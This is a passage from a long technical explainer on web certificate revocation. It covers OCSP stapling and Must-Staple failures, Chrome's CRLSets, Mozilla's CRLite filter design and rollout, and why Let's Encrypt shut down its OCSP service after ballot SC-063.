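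Some answers that did arrive were unusable. Eight responders persistently sent malformed data, such as an empty reply or the single character "0". Another 15 sent answers dated slightly in the future, and 85 sent answers that became valid at the moment of the request, so a browser with a slow clock would reject them. This bears out Sleevi's concern. Five responders answered "good" for at least one certificate that the same CA's CRL listed as revoked, and a compulsory staple offers no protection in that case.

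Chung and colleagues still concluded that the responders were reliable enough. The median response was valid for a week, so a server that fetched each new response well before the old one expired could easily withstand an outage of a few hours.

Browsers were a bigger obstacle. The team set up a site that had a Must-Staple certificate but sent no staple, and visited it with 16 combinations of browser and operating system. All 16 requested a staple, but only Firefox on Windows, macOS, Linux and Android refused the connection. Firefox on iPhones, Chrome, Safari, Opera, Internet Explorer and Edge accepted the certificate, and none of them queried the CA instead. Firefox on iPhones appears to have kept this behaviour, since a user reported it to Mozilla years later in *OCSP Must-Staple Behavior Observations in Firefox (Including iOS Platform)*.

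To test the servers, Chung and colleagues built their own responder that they could make fail on purpose. Apache and Nginx stapled only if the administrator switched stapling on. With it on, they behaved as follows.

| What a server should do | Apache 2.4.18 | Nginx 1.13.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch an answer before the first visitor arrives | No, the first visitor has to wait | No, the first visitor gets no staple |
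| Store the answer for later visitors | Yes | Yes |
| Stop using an answer once it expires | No | Yes |
| Keep a valid answer if the responder fails | No | Yes |

Firefox would therefore refuse the first visitor's connection to an Nginx site with a Must-Staple certificate, even when the CA's responder was working. Apache's faults were worse, because they could make a site fail during a responder outage that need not have affected it.

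### How a CA outage became a website outage

Suppose shop.example runs on Apache and has a cached OCSP response that is valid for four more days. Apache requests a newer one while the CA's responder is down. It should keep the old response and try again later, but in the 2018 tests it deleted the old response. It then sent no staple if the responder was unreachable, and stapled the error if the responder returned one. In either case, a browser that enforced Must-Staple would refuse the connection. If the shop had never used stapling, a soft-failing browser would have opened the site despite the outage.

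Even without Must-Staple, stapling an expired answer could be worse than stapling none. In December 2016 Let's Encrypt sent out expired answers for about 32 hours. It normally signed a new answer after three days and made each one valid for seven, leaving a renewal margin of four days between planned renewal and expiry. On 8 December a database query that usually took two minutes began taking more than 50. The CA fell behind on signing, and by 12 December some answers had expired. Let's Encrypt had no alert for a shrinking margin. According to Let's Encrypt's *Expired OCSP responses, December 12*, visitors to some sites that used stapling saw warnings. One site owner replied that with Apache and Chrome, the browser closed the connection without explanation.

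Better server software could not have made up for a CA's failure to sign fresh answers, but it could have helped in May 2017, when a software update at Let's Encrypt caused a growing number of OCSP requests to fail. For about 12 hours, stored copies on a delivery network hid most of the failures. Then the copies expired together, and the resulting surge of requests looked so much like an attack that internet providers began filtering it out. Let's Encrypt's *May 19, 2017* (2017) reports that about 80% of requests failed over the next 17 hours. A server that had kept an answer with four days left could have continued stapling it throughout. After an earlier outage, Let's Encrypt's staff had advised in *OCSP server returns unauthorized status* that a server should keep its latest answer until it has a fresher one.

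Cloudflare showed that reliable stapling was possible. It originally fetched an answer only when a visitor needed one, so the first visitor in each region did not get one. In 2017 it moved to a central service that fetched answers before the old ones expired, queued failed requests for another attempt and never stored an invalid answer. Cloudflare then stapled answers to more than 99.9% of connections, despite problems at some CAs. One CA issued answers that lasted an hour and published each replacement only as the old one expired, which left no time to fetch it. At another, about one request in six failed because some of its responders had broken down without the CA noticing. Browsers had ignored such faults for years, so CAs had received few complaints.

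Ristić says Microsoft's IIS server and the open-source server Caddy also handle stapling robustly. But most site owners had neither Cloudflare's engineers nor one of these servers. Helme observes that few wanted their site's availability to depend on a responder they didn't control.

Chung and colleagues thought that a handful of CAs, browser makers and server developers could fix the problems. They also saw that none of them might start, because browsers had little reason to hard-fail until servers and responders improved. Let's Encrypt gave much the same reasons six years later, when it announced that it would stop accepting Must-Staple requests in 2025. In *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, Aas (2024) wrote that the extension had never gained wide browser support and that popular servers still stapled in ways that risked serious downtime.

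When it dropped the extension, Let's Encrypt chose to refuse requests that still asked for it. It could have ignored the old setting and issued ordinary certificates, but a participant in *What will happen to Must-Staple* objected that this would silently override a security decision the site owner had made. Because requests were refused, a forgotten setting could prevent a site from renewing its certificate, so Horn, in *Remove deprecated OCSP stapling functionality*, asked the makers of the firewall software pfSense to delete the option. Few people were affected. When the hosting company WordPress VIP gave up stapling in 2025, it found no active customer with a Must-Staple certificate, according to its *Ending OCSP Stapling Support* (2025).

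### Why a seven-day certificate does the same job

A Must-Staple certificate is useful to a thief only while the thief has a current "good" OCSP answer, so it effectively expires every few days unless the CA signs a new one. In *Short-lived certs*, Markham (2014) used this to argue that very short certificates need no revocation information at all. He reasoned that a wrongly issued three-day certificate carries about the same risk as a one-year certificate for which an attacker has saved a three-day OCSP answer.

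The timeline below compares a 200-day certificate that needs a seven-day staple with a certificate that lasts seven days. Both begin on day 0.

| Time | 200-day certificate with Must-Staple | Seven-day certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The CA signs a "good" answer valid until day 7 | The CA signs a certificate valid until day 7 |
| Minutes later | A thief copies the key and saves the answer | A thief copies the key |
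| Day 1 | The owner notices, and the CA revokes the certificate | The owner notices and gets a certificate for a new key |
| Days 1 to 7 | Browsers accept the old certificate with the saved answer | Browsers accept the old certificate |
| Day 7 | The answer expires, and browsers reject the certificate with 193 days left | The certificate expires, and browsers reject it |

The maximum exposure window is seven days in both cases. Revoking the long certificate on day 1 doesn't shorten it, because the thief already has an OCSP response that the CA can't take back. The exposure ends because the CA refuses to sign another.

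A long-lived certificate with Must-Staple needs more infrastructure than a short-lived one to achieve the same effect. Each handshake carries two signed objects, the certificate and the staple. The server has to renew both, and the CA has to run a responder. The number of signatures is about the same. If the CA signs every three days for 200 days, it produces one certificate and about 67 OCSP responses under Must-Staple, or about 67 short-lived certificates. Langley also judged the two approaches equal in effect but thought the staple "less efficient" (ImperialViolet).

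In 2014 there was still a good reason to prefer Must-Staple to short-lived certificates. In Markham's discussion, Hallam-Baker agreed that the two offered much the same security, but pointed out that most servers could already fetch OCSP responses and had no standard way to fetch new certificates. Automatic renewal has since removed that obstacle, and Let's Encrypt now offers six-day certificates.

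The two certificates give equal protection only once the CA stops signing. If nobody notices the theft, a thief with the long certificate can keep collecting fresh "good" answers for 200 days. A thief with the seven-day certificate can use it for at most a week, provided the site creates a new key at each renewal. If the site keeps the same key, the thief can copy each new certificate from the site's public handshake and use it with the stolen key.

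Revocation can be faster than waiting for a short-lived certificate to expire if the CA revokes the certificate before anyone has stored an answer about it. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert reported that opponents of short certificates in the CA/Browser Forum had argued that CAs often revoke wrongly issued certificates this quickly. With Must-Staple, such a certificate would be useless at once, while a seven-day certificate would work for the rest of the week. This advantage disappears if the attacker obtains a "good" answer first, which takes a single request to the responder.

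Brian Smith raised a different objection in the same discussion. An OCSP responder that answers "good" only for certificates in the CA's records provides a second check that the CA really issued them. A short-lived certificate without a staple loses that check in the days just after issuance, when he thought the risk was highest. Certificate Transparency logs now partly replace that check.

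## Revocation lists sent by browser vendors, from CRLSets to CRLite

Stapling left browsers dependent on the website's server and the CA's responder. Browser makers could instead collect revocations themselves and send them to every browser in advance, through the channel that already delivered updates. Google announced in February 2012 that Chrome would do this. According to ImperialViolet, Chris Bailey and Kirk Hall of the CA AffirmTrust had proposed the idea to the CA/Browser Forum in April 2011.

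### Why a list sent in advance is harder to block

As Gibson argued, a laptop that has downloaded a revocation at home can act on it even on a café network that a thief controls. An attacker can defeat an online check by blocking it during the attack, but can defeat a list only by blocking the victim's updates continuously from the moment of revocation, as ImperialViolet pointed out. A thief in a café can't do that, but a government that controls a country's connections might, as might anyone who controls the only network a device uses.

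The result then depends on how the browser treats an old list. In a 2020 trial of Firefox's current system, the browser went back to OCSP if its stored data was too old, according to Insufficient Coffee (2020), a blog by Mozilla's J.C. Jones. Mozilla has since turned off OCSP for domain-validated certificates, the ordinary kind for which the CA checks only control of the domain. If a copy of Firefox has received no updates for a month, it cannot tell that a CA revoked such a certificate last week, and it accepts the certificate as a soft-failing browser would.

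A browser could instead refuse to open any site once its list reached a certain age, but that would bring back the problems of hard-fail. A laptop that had been off for a month couldn't open any sites until it had downloaded a new list, and a hotel's Wi-Fi login page might block the download.

### DigiNotar and the emergency lists

In the summer of 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, to issue more than 500 fraudulent certificates. Someone used one of them, for Google's domains, to intercept the traffic of Gmail users in Iran. Chrome exposed the attack because the browser came with a short list of the CAs allowed to certify Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it.

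DigiNotar could revoke the fraudulent certificates it knew about, but its records did not include all of them, so no list of serial numbers could be complete. Browser makers had to stop trusting DigiNotar itself, which meant that browsers also rejected the certificates of its legitimate customers, including Dutch government sites.

They did this with software updates, the usual response to a serious incident at the time, because neither Chrome's list nor Firefox's existed yet. But a Chrome update took effect only when the user restarted the browser. Google wanted something lighter, so it created the CRLSet, a list that Chrome can load while running. Chrome's "component updater" can replace parts of the browser without updating the whole application, according to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

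In December 2012, Chrome detected another unauthorised certificate for Google's domains, and Google traced it to a subordinate CA certificate that the Turkish CA TurkTrust had issued by mistake. Google blocked the subordinate certificate through Chrome's revocation list the next day.

The Chromium Projects still give emergency blocking as the main purpose of CRLSets, but the lists also contain some everyday revocations. Google gathers these by downloading each CRL at most once every few hours. It decides which to include and does not publish its process. In 2012 Langley invited CAs to contribute CRLs that followed the standard and that Google could download automatically. Google would favour CRLs that covered EV certificates and those that gave reasons for revocation, because the reasons would let it leave out administrative revocations, which he thought were the vast majority.

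In 2024, Chrome began to block certificates with stolen keys more systematically. In May, Chrome Security's *CABF F2F 62 Chrome Browser Update* (2024) announced an experiment with website certificates in pre-release versions. Taylor's *Q2 2024 Summary from Chrome Security* (2024) reported that by July, Chrome was enforcing revocations with the keyCompromise code, normally within 24 to 48 hours. In October, Chrome Security's *Chrome Root Program* (2024) reported that all versions now covered both keyCompromise and privilegeWithdrawn, the code for certificates that the holder misused or that contain inaccurate information.

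This is much better protection than Chrome offered in 2014, but it relies on the reason code. If the owner of shop.example discovers a theft and revokes the certificate with a tool that gives no reason by default, Chrome has no sign that the case is urgent. In 2025, Mozilla counted about 35,000 revocations in a recent CRLSet, roughly 1% of the four million in total. Taylor also warned that the approach would not work for a mass revocation, because Google caps the size of the list.

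Mozilla compiles OneCRL, Firefox's emergency revocation list. Under an early plan, Mozilla's *Security/Features/Browser CRL*, browsers would regularly receive revocations regardless of which sites the user visited. OneCRL turned out narrower, dealing mainly with CAs' own certificates in cases of compromise or malpractice. Mozilla's *OneCRL does not appear to be working in Fenix* gives an example from Kazakhstan, where the government told citizens in 2019 to install a root certificate that would let it read their encrypted traffic. Mozilla blocked the certificate.

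The same bug report shows that delivery can fail unnoticed. Developers investigating a seemingly harmless error found that OneCRL was not loading at all in Firefox for Android (code-named Fenix). The counter that should have recorded each update was still at zero. An old or empty list causes no error when a user opens a website, so someone has to check separately that devices are receiving the current list.

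### What goes into CRLite

CRLite removes the need to choose which revocations to send. Researchers led by James Larisch proposed it in 2017, and Mozilla soon built a version, but it was too large to turn on for everyone. By mid-2024, a user would have had to download about 26 MB every ten days. Schanck then designed a more compact file.

To build the file, Mozilla's server collects certificates from the Certificate Transparency logs and revocations from CRLs. For each unexpired certificate, it stores a hash of the issuer's public key, the serial number and the expiry time to the nearest hour. It finds the CRLs through addresses that CAs have to enter in the Common CA Database, which browser makers share. Mozilla's *Revocation Reason Codes for TLS Server Certificates* (2022) introduced that requirement. Mozilla's earlier version took the CRL addresses from the certificates themselves, so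 it left out Let's Encrypt and other CAs that published revocations only through OCSP.

The file can be complete only if the CAs' entries are complete. In April 2026, Google's own CA, Google Trust Services (2026), reported that it had not disclosed every CRL address that appears in certificates issued by its root CAs.

CRLite also has a gap for recently issued certificates. When a CA submits a certificate to a log, the log returns a signed timestamp promising to publish the entry within a set period, typically 24 hours, so Mozilla may not see a new certificate until that period has passed. Each CRLite file therefore lists which timestamps it covers, with a margin for the delay, and Firefox does not use it for newer certificates. As a result, a certificate may go uncovered for its first day or two. This matters because, as Schanck notes, CAs are most likely to revoke a certificate soon after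 issuing it. A newer log format that numbers the entries should let Mozilla close most of the gap.

### How the two-level filter works

Schanck's file, which he calls a clubcard, consists mainly of two tables of bits. To look up a certificate, Firefox computes a hash from its issuer and serial number. The hash selects positions in a table, and Firefox checks whether the number of ones at those positions is even or odd. Mozilla's server fills in the tables by solving a large set of equations, so that the counts are even for every revoked certificate.

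Suppose a CA has issued certificates 1 to 16 and revoked 5 and 12. The server builds a first table so that two even-or-odd tests both give "even" for 5 and 12. The results for the other 14 certificates are effectively random, so each has a one in four chance of getting "even" twice. Three or four false matches are therefore expected. Say these are 3, 9 and 14.

The server has a list of all 16 certificates, so it can run the tests on each one and find the false matches before it publishes anything. It then builds a second table with a single test, whose result is even for 5 and 12 and odd for 3, 9 and 14.

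| Certificate | First table | Second table | Firefox's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 12 | Even, even | Even | Revoked |
| 3, 9 and 14 | Even, even | Odd | Not revoked |
| The other 11 | At least one odd | Not needed | Not revoked |

Each result that the server fixes in advance takes about one bit. The first table fixes two results for each of two certificates, and the second fixes one result for each of five, for a total of 4 + 5 = 9 bits. A plain list with one bit per certificate would take 16. The saving grows when revocations are rarer. With ten revoked certificates out of 1,000, the best first table has six tests, and the two tables together take about 86 bits, compared with 1,000 for a plain list. More tests would leave fewer false matches for the second table, but each test adds a bit for every revoked certificate. Schanck balances the two by using log₂((n − r)/r) tests, rounded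 down, where n is the number of known certificates and r is the number revoked.

The answers are exact only for certificates the server included when it built the tables. If the CA issues number 17 after that, the server has not checked it for false matches, and it has a one in eight chance of passing all three tests and looking revoked. Firefox therefore checks the timestamps first. If a log publishes an entry after its deadline, Firefox can still reject a good certificate.

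### The smallest possible file

There is a limit to how small such a file can be. The number of ways to choose r revoked certificates from n known ones is the binomial coefficient C(n, r), and the file has to distinguish between all of them. This takes about log₂ C(n, r) bits. For large numbers that is close to

n × H(r/n), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain it is whether a given certificate is revoked. It is 0 if the CAs have revoked none or all of the certificates, and reaches its maximum of 1 if they have revoked half.

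On 31 October 2024 Mozilla's server knew of 903 million valid certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones. The revocation rate was 0.96%, which gives H ≈ 0.0784. The minimum was therefore

903,000,000 × 0.0784 ≈ 70.8 million bits, or about 8.8 MB.

Schanck's file for that day took 7.0 MB. This is below the limit because the formula applies only when every certificate is equally likely to be revoked, and some CAs revoke far more than others. Take two CAs with 1,000 certificates each, one of which has revoked 20 and the other none. Encoding them as a single group with a 1% revocation rate takes 2,000 × H(0.01) ≈ 162 bits. Encoding them separately takes 1,000 × H(0.02) ≈ 141 bits for the first and none for the second, apart from a note that it has revoked nothing. A clubcard groups certificates by issuer, which lowers the limit to the sum of nᵢ × H(rᵢ/nᵢ) over all issuers, where issuer i has revoked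 rᵢ of its nᵢ certificates.

| Ways to encode the revocations of 31 October 2024 | Size |
|---|---|
| One bit for every known certificate | 113 MB |
| Mozilla's earlier version of CRLite | 15.1 MB |
| Limit without grouping | 8.8 MB |
| Schanck's clubcard, grouped by issuer | 7.0 MB |
| Limit with grouping by issuer | 6.31 MB |
| Limit with grouping by issuer and hour of expiry | 5.17 MB |

Grouping by expiry time as well would help because CAs often revoke certificates that they issued around the same time, and those tend to expire together. But the file has to describe every group, and describing so many small groups takes up part of the space saved.

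The same method would also shrink Chrome's list. The CRLSet of 16 October 2024 used 540 kB to list 28,669 certificates. On the same day Schanck found 28,575 revocations with the keyCompromise code and encoded them in 85 kB.

### How CRLite reached Firefox users

Firefox downloads a full snapshot at intervals and, in between, small updates that encode only the new revocations. Mozilla can save bandwidth by sending both less often. Schanck estimated the bandwidth needed for several schedules, assuming snapshots of 7.72 MB.

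| Days between snapshots | Hours between updates | Average download per day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 493 kB |
| 45 | 12 | 279 kB |
| 90 | 24 | 193 kB |
| 180 | 48 | 150 kB |

Mozilla used the fastest schedule in Nightly, Firefox's test version, and chose updates every 12 hours with a snapshot every 45 days for the general release. In 2025 Mozilla put the average download at 300 kB a day. Downloading every CRL daily would take about a thousand times as much data.

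Mozilla began rolling out CRLite gradually in Firefox 135 and extended it to all desktop users with version 137 in April 2025. At first, if CRLite showed a certificate as revoked and the certificate had an OCSP address, Firefox also checked with the CA over OCSP, and relied on CRLite alone only if the CA did not respond. Mozilla switched off OCSP for domain-validated certificates with version 142 in August 2025.

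In Nightly, CRLite handled about 93% of revocation checks. Another 5% concerned certificates that the files did not cover, probably a mix of new certificates and ones from private CAs. The remaining 2% came from users who had not downloaded any files. Live OCSP queries fell from 17% of checks to 2%. As CRLite's share of checks rose from zero to 80% during Mozilla's rollout, the median TLS handshake time fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. In an earlier experiment, the mean fell from 172.4 to 143.4 milliseconds, mainly because Firefox no longer had to wait for CAs.

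Some users had no protection even though their version of Firefox supported CRLite. In May 2025 someone tested a fresh installation of Firefox 138 with a certificate that Let's Encrypt had revoked nine days earlier. Firefox accepted it, even after several restarts and five-minute waits. According to a reply in mgoodwin's *Implement a CRLite based revocation mechanism*, the project's tracking page, the likely cause was that the installer did not include any CRLite files and the browser looked for new ones only when it was idle. Once the files had arrived, Firefox rejected the certificate.

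### What a mass revocation would do

A mass revocation is the hardest test for any list, because the amount of data jumps when browsers need it most. Schanck worked through a hypothetical CA about the size of Let's Encrypt's busiest subordinate CA. It issues 2 million certificates a day, each valid for 90 days, so 180 million are valid at any time. It normally revokes 0.1% of them. Since a clubcard can be up to 13% larger than the theoretical limit, the CA's share of the file is

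1.13 × 180,000,000 × H(0.001) ≈ 2.3 million bits, or 0.29 MB.

Now suppose the CA discovers that its checks of domain control were faulty for a week, which affects 14 million certificates. The table shows the CA's share of the file if it revokes all of them, half of them, or half of all the certificates it has issued.

| What the CA revokes | Grouped by issuer | Grouped by issuer and expiry |
|---|---|---|
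| 0.1%, as usual | 0.29 MB | 0.29 MB |
| All 14 million from the faulty week | 10.1 MB | 0.27 MB |
| A random half of those 14 million | 6.1 MB | 2.24 MB |
| A random half of all 180 million | 25.4 MB | 25.4 MB |

(Schanck gives 10.6 MB for revoking the whole week, using a revocation rate of 8.5%. But 14 million out of 180 million, plus the usual 0.1% of the rest, is 7.9%, which gives 10.1 MB.)

If the certificates are grouped by expiry, revoking all of that week's certificates takes less space in the file than revoking half of them. The file can record that everything in those groups is revoked, whereas it has to identify each certificate if the CA revokes only some. The CA's share of the file even falls slightly below normal, because the few certificates from that week that were already revoked no longer have to be identified individually.

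Mozilla grouped certificates only by issuer when Schanck made these calculations, so the faulty week would have more than doubled the 7.0 MB snapshot, which is still manageable on a desktop computer. A CRLSet uses about 19 bytes per certificate, so adding 14 million certificates would take more than 260 MB. In 2025 Mozilla was working on new ways to group certificates so that mass revocations would take less space.

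### What browsers and other software do now

In March 2026 Chrome still relied on CRLSets and left online checks off by default, according to The Chromium Projects. Microsoft builds Edge on the same code, and its administrator guide also lists online checks as off by default. Google said in a 2024 statement, quoted in *Chrome's Entrust Certificate Distrust*, that Chrome on iPhones has to rely on Apple's certificate checks because Apple's policies don't let Google use its own.

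Apple told developers in 2017 that its devices would regularly download a compact list of revocations and confirm any match with a live OCSP query. Mozilla's *Fast, private and secure (pick three)* claimed in 2025 that other browsers' lists hold only a small fraction of all revocations, but Mozilla published a figure only for Chrome.

Firefox for Android used to check OCSP only for EV certificates (jcj, *Enable CRLite telemetry-mode on mobile in Nightly*). Mozilla announced in November 2025 that version 145 added CRLite (*Firefox for Android Release Notes*). Phones download a version of the CRLite files labelled "priority" (jschanck, *Enable CRLite on mobile*). The label suggests that this version covers only a selection of certificates, so Android users may not have the complete coverage that Mozilla advertises for desktops.

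Mozilla may become more selective about which revocations Firefox checks. In 2025 it argued that Firefox had to check every revocation because the reason codes were unreliable. In March 2026, Wilson (2026) proposed in *Mozilla News* to make the codes reliable by dividing them into two classes, "security-significant" and "administrative", partly to help CRLite grow. The CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026) record that Dimitris Zacharopoulos of the CA HARICA asked Mozilla to define the two classes more concretely, and Wilson agreed that this was needed.

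Outside browsers, whether a program checks for revocation depends mostly on the operating system. Ochtman explains in *Upki* that Windows and macOS provide revocation checking as a system service, but Linux programs generally do not check at all. A package manager or script that fetches data over HTTPS on Linux may therefore accept a stolen certificate until it expires. This affects a great deal of traffic between servers.

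Ochtman and other developers are building a remedy named upki, with funding from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux. It downloads Mozilla's CRLite data and makes it available to other programs. *Try the upki preview for Ubuntu* (2026), posted in July, describes a test version that checks for new data every two hours. With a modified copy of OpenSSL, the command-line tool curl rejects a revoked certificate without any change to curl. Programs that replace or turn off OpenSSL's checks would need separate work. The developers called the preview experimental and aimed to include upki by default in Ubuntu 26.10.

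### How far CRLite refutes the case against revocation

With CRLite, a browser can keep an almost complete list of revoked certificates by downloading about 300 kB a day. This disproves the strongest version of the claim that revocation can't work on the web. Langley objected to asking the CA during each connection, and Gibson objected that Google's list left out nearly all revocations. CRLite avoids both problems, reveals nothing about the user's browsing, speeds up connections and works on a hostile network.

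CRLite shortens only the part of the exposure window in which a published revocation is reaching the browser. In the earlier example of a stolen key that the owner notices after 30 days, a stored OCSP answer could keep the certificate working until day 41. Firefox with CRLite would normally stop accepting the certificate by about day 32, but CRLite does not shorten the 30 days before the owner notices the theft.

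A slow CA can also cancel out the benefit of fast updates, because a browser that updates every 12 hours can't act on a revocation that the CA has not yet published. In July 2024, DigiCert had to revoke certificates because some of the values it used to check control of domains were missing an underscore. It stretched the 24-hour deadline for revoking them to 120 hours, according to a thread on Mozilla's tracker.

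Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage in both cases, and they also reduce the amount of data Firefox has to download for CRLite. Firefox needs full snapshots because combining more than a year of small updates would slow down each check. Schanck calculated that if no certificate lasted more than 90 days, Mozilla could probably stop sending snapshots and, with better compression, reduce the download to about 107 kB a day.

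## Why Let's Encrypt shut down OCSP

Browsers that use CRLite or Chrome's CRLSets have little need for OCSP responders, because both are built from the CRLs that CAs publish. But industry rules still required every CA to run a responder, while CRLs for website certificates were optional. Until 2022, Let's Encrypt published revocations of website certificates only through OCSP. It couldn't close its responders until both the CA/Browser Forum and Microsoft had changed their rules.

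### The rule changes that made OCSP optional

The Forum's change was ballot SC-063, proposed by Ryan Dickson and Chris Clements of Chrome's root programme. It made OCSP optional and required CAs to publish complete CRLs, either whole or split into parts. CAs also no longer had to revoke short-lived certificates or put a CRL or OCSP address in them. The ballot defined "short-lived" as ten days or less, falling to seven days from 15 March 2026. Ten days was also the longest that a CRL or an OCSP response could remain valid.

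Voting on the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* closed on 13 July 2023. Twenty-eight CAs voted in favour and one, Certinomis, voted against. Google, Mozilla and Apple, the three browser makers that voted, all supported it. The new rules took effect on 15 March 2024.

In *SC-63*, Dickson and Clements put privacy first among their reasons, because a data breach or subpoena could expose people's browsing through a CA's OCSP logs. They added that responders were expensive to run reliably and had frequent faults. They also considered relying on stapling, but in February 2023 only about 0.06% of valid certificates had the Must-Staple extension, and servers stapled an answer on about 8% of connections in a test version of Firefox. Even universal stapling would have left every website dependent on the CAs' responders.

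A Microsoft employee endorsed the ballot, but Microsoft did not vote, and its own root programme still required an OCSP address in every website certificate. A CA that dropped OCSP would have broken the terms on which Windows trusted it. Microsoft later attributed the requirement to "platform constraints" in a presentation to the Forum. In October, Sokol (2024) announced in *Microsoft Face to Face Presentation* that CAs would be able to use OCSP, CRLs or both, with an expected start date of 1 November. If a certificate has no OCSP address, Microsoft wants the CRL that covers it to stay under 10 MB so that Windows users are still protected during a mass revocation.

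### How Let's Encrypt closed the service

In *Intent to End OCSP Service*, Let's Encrypt had called Microsoft the last obstacle and promised a timetable once that obstacle was gone. It published the timetable about two months after Microsoft's announcement.

| Date | What Let's Encrypt did |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Announced CRLs for website certificates |
| July 2024 | Announced that it intended to end OCSP |
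| 5 December 2024 | Published the timetable |
| 30 January 2025 | Began refusing Must-Staple requests, except from accounts that had recently used the extension |
| 7 May 2025 | Refused all Must-Staple requests and stopped putting OCSP addresses in new certificates |
| 6 August 2025 | Switched off its responders |

Let's Encrypt had to wait 91 days between the last two steps because its certificates lasted 90 days and SC-063 requires a CA to keep a responder running while any valid, unrevoked certificate contains its address. Two examples posted by Wikimedia engineers show the changeover. A certificate valid from 6 May had an OCSP address and expired on 4 August, while one valid from 8 May had no OCSP address. By 6 August, every Let's Encrypt certificate with an OCSP address had expired.

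### Privacy first, then simpler operation

Aas's *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* gives privacy as the main reason for the shutdown, since OCSP requests show the CA which sites people visit. Let's Encrypt deliberately kept no record of this, but it could have kept one by accident, or a government could have forced it to. With the responders shut down, Let's Encrypt no longer receives this information.

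Ristić points out that OCSP requests were unencrypted, so anyone who could intercept the requests sent to just a few large CAs would also get a good picture of who was visiting which sites. TLS usually reveals the site's name too, but he thought a government would find it harder to collect names that way.

The second reason was to keep Let's Encrypt's systems simple, which makes them more reliable and easier to keep within the rules. At its peak in early 2025, the OCSP service handled about 340 billion requests a month. The content delivery network caching the answers handled more than 140,000 requests a second, and Let's Encrypt's own servers handled another 15,000. The delivery company Akamai had donated its share of the work for ten years, so Let's Encrypt saves mainly on its own equipment and staff time. Let's Encrypt had not disclosed the cost when Ristić wrote about the decision.

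Signing the answers is a burden too. The CA in Schanck's example has 180 million valid certificates and issues 2 million a day. If it signs a new OCSP answer for each valid certificate every three days, as Let's Encrypt did in 2016, it needs 60 million signatures a day. That is about 700 a second, or 30 for every certificate it issues. A CRL needs only one signature, however many certificates it covers. According to Google Trust Services' *April 2025* (2025), signing OCSP answers takes up much of a CA's signing capacity and can slow the issuing of replacements after a mass revocation.

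### CRLs replaced OCSP, not shorter lifetimes

Let's Encrypt replaced OCSP with CRLs, which Aas named as the replacement when he announced the timetable and again on the day of the shutdown. The certificates it issued after removing the OCSP addresses still lasted 90 days, and it still revoked them when necessary. People often describe the end of OCSP as part of the move to short-lived certificates. Ristić, for example, wrote that the industry was "sidestepping the problem" of revocation by making certificates expire sooner. The two changes are easy to confuse because SC-063 dealt with both.

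Let's Encrypt decided separately to offer six-day certificates and to shorten its standard ones to 45 days. Both changes help keep CRLs short, but the OCSP shutdown didn't depend on them.

### Software that checked only OCSP

Wayne Thayer raised the most serious objection while the Forum was discussing the ballot. In *Discussion Period Begins* (Thayer, 2023), he accepted that OCSP was unreliable, but argued that the volume of traffic showed the developers of many programs still thought it worth using. Let's Encrypt's 340 billion requests a month support his argument. A program that checks only OCSP can no longer learn that Let's Encrypt has revoked a certificate.

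Most such programs soft-fail, so they keep working and their users notice nothing. But they may now accept a revoked certificate for up to 90 days, whereas a stored OCSP answer would typically have expired within a week. Losing OCSP matters mainly when the attacker couldn't have blocked the check, as with a fraudulent website that people reach over an ordinary connection.

Software on Windows is less exposed. According to Microsoft's *Crypt32 certificate revocation list (CRL) semantics*, when an application requests an online check, Windows first looks for a stapled answer, then for a stored answer or list. Failing that, it tries the certificate's OCSP address, and then its CRL address. With a new Let's Encrypt certificate, it skips the OCSP step and uses the CRL. On Linux, most programs had never checked revocation.

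Dickson and Clements reported that no software developer had raised concerns with them about CRL support since they first presented the proposal in October 2022. This is weak evidence, since developers of old or neglected software are unlikely to follow the Forum's discussions. Let's Encrypt gave more than a year's notice and warned people who used its certificates for VPNs and other non-browser connections. Before May 2025, site owners could also test the change by requesting certificates without OCSP addresses, according to Let's Encrypt's *Removing OCSP URLs from Certificates*.

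Some systems broke anyway, and Wikimedia's engineers reported problems in production as soon as the addresses disappeared. The CA Certainly removed OCSP addresses from its own certificates on 23 May 2025, believing that it had updated every system that used them. Its test websites went down the next day because a start-up script needed an OCSP address in each certificate and restarted repeatedly when there was none. djeffery (2025), in *Certainly*, reported that the sites were down for 49 hours because the engineer on duty assumed the problem would clear up by itself. Only test sites were affected, but a CA's customers could overlook a system just as Certainly did.

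### Larger downloads and slower news

Thayer also argued that OCSP was more efficient for checking a single certificate. AWS (2025) puts an OCSP exchange at a few hundred bytes, while a CRL can be hundreds of kilobytes or more. Software that fetches its own CRLs, unlike a browser with CRLite or CRLSets, has to wait for that download.

Microsoft recommends two remedies. One is to fetch the next list before the current one expires. Suppose a CA publishes a list every morning at 08:00 and each list is valid for two days. Monday's list expires at 08:00 on Wednesday, a day after Tuesday's list becomes available. If the CA marks each list with the time the next one will be published, Windows fetches Tuesday's list at a random time between 10:24 on Tuesday and 06:48 on Wednesday. Fetching early means the user doesn't have to wait, and the random timing keeps computers from all contacting the CA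 at once. Windows stops fetching new lists early if nothing uses them.

The other remedy is to split the list. Each certificate contains the address of its part of the list, so the CA has to divide its certificates into groups before it knows which ones it will revoke. GlobalSign's CRL grew by about 35 bytes per revoked certificate after Heartbleed. At that rate, a 10 MB list can hold roughly 285,000 certificates. Schanck's CA, with 180 million certificates, would need about 630 lists to stay within Microsoft's limit even if it had to revoke them all.

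Splitting also affects privacy. Thayer pointed out that SC-063 doesn't stop a CA from making the parts so small that each covers a single website. Downloading one would then reveal as much as an OCSP request. A list that covers 285,000 certificates reveals very little, so Microsoft's size limit needn't undermine the privacy gain.

Revocations can also take longer to reach computers through CRLs than through OCSP. Suppose a computer downloads a CA's list on Monday while visiting another site, and the CA revokes shop.example's certificate on Tuesday. When the computer visits shop.example for the first time on Wednesday, it may rely on Monday's list and accept the certificate. With OCSP, it would have had no stored answer for that certificate, so it would have queried the CA and probably received the revoked status.

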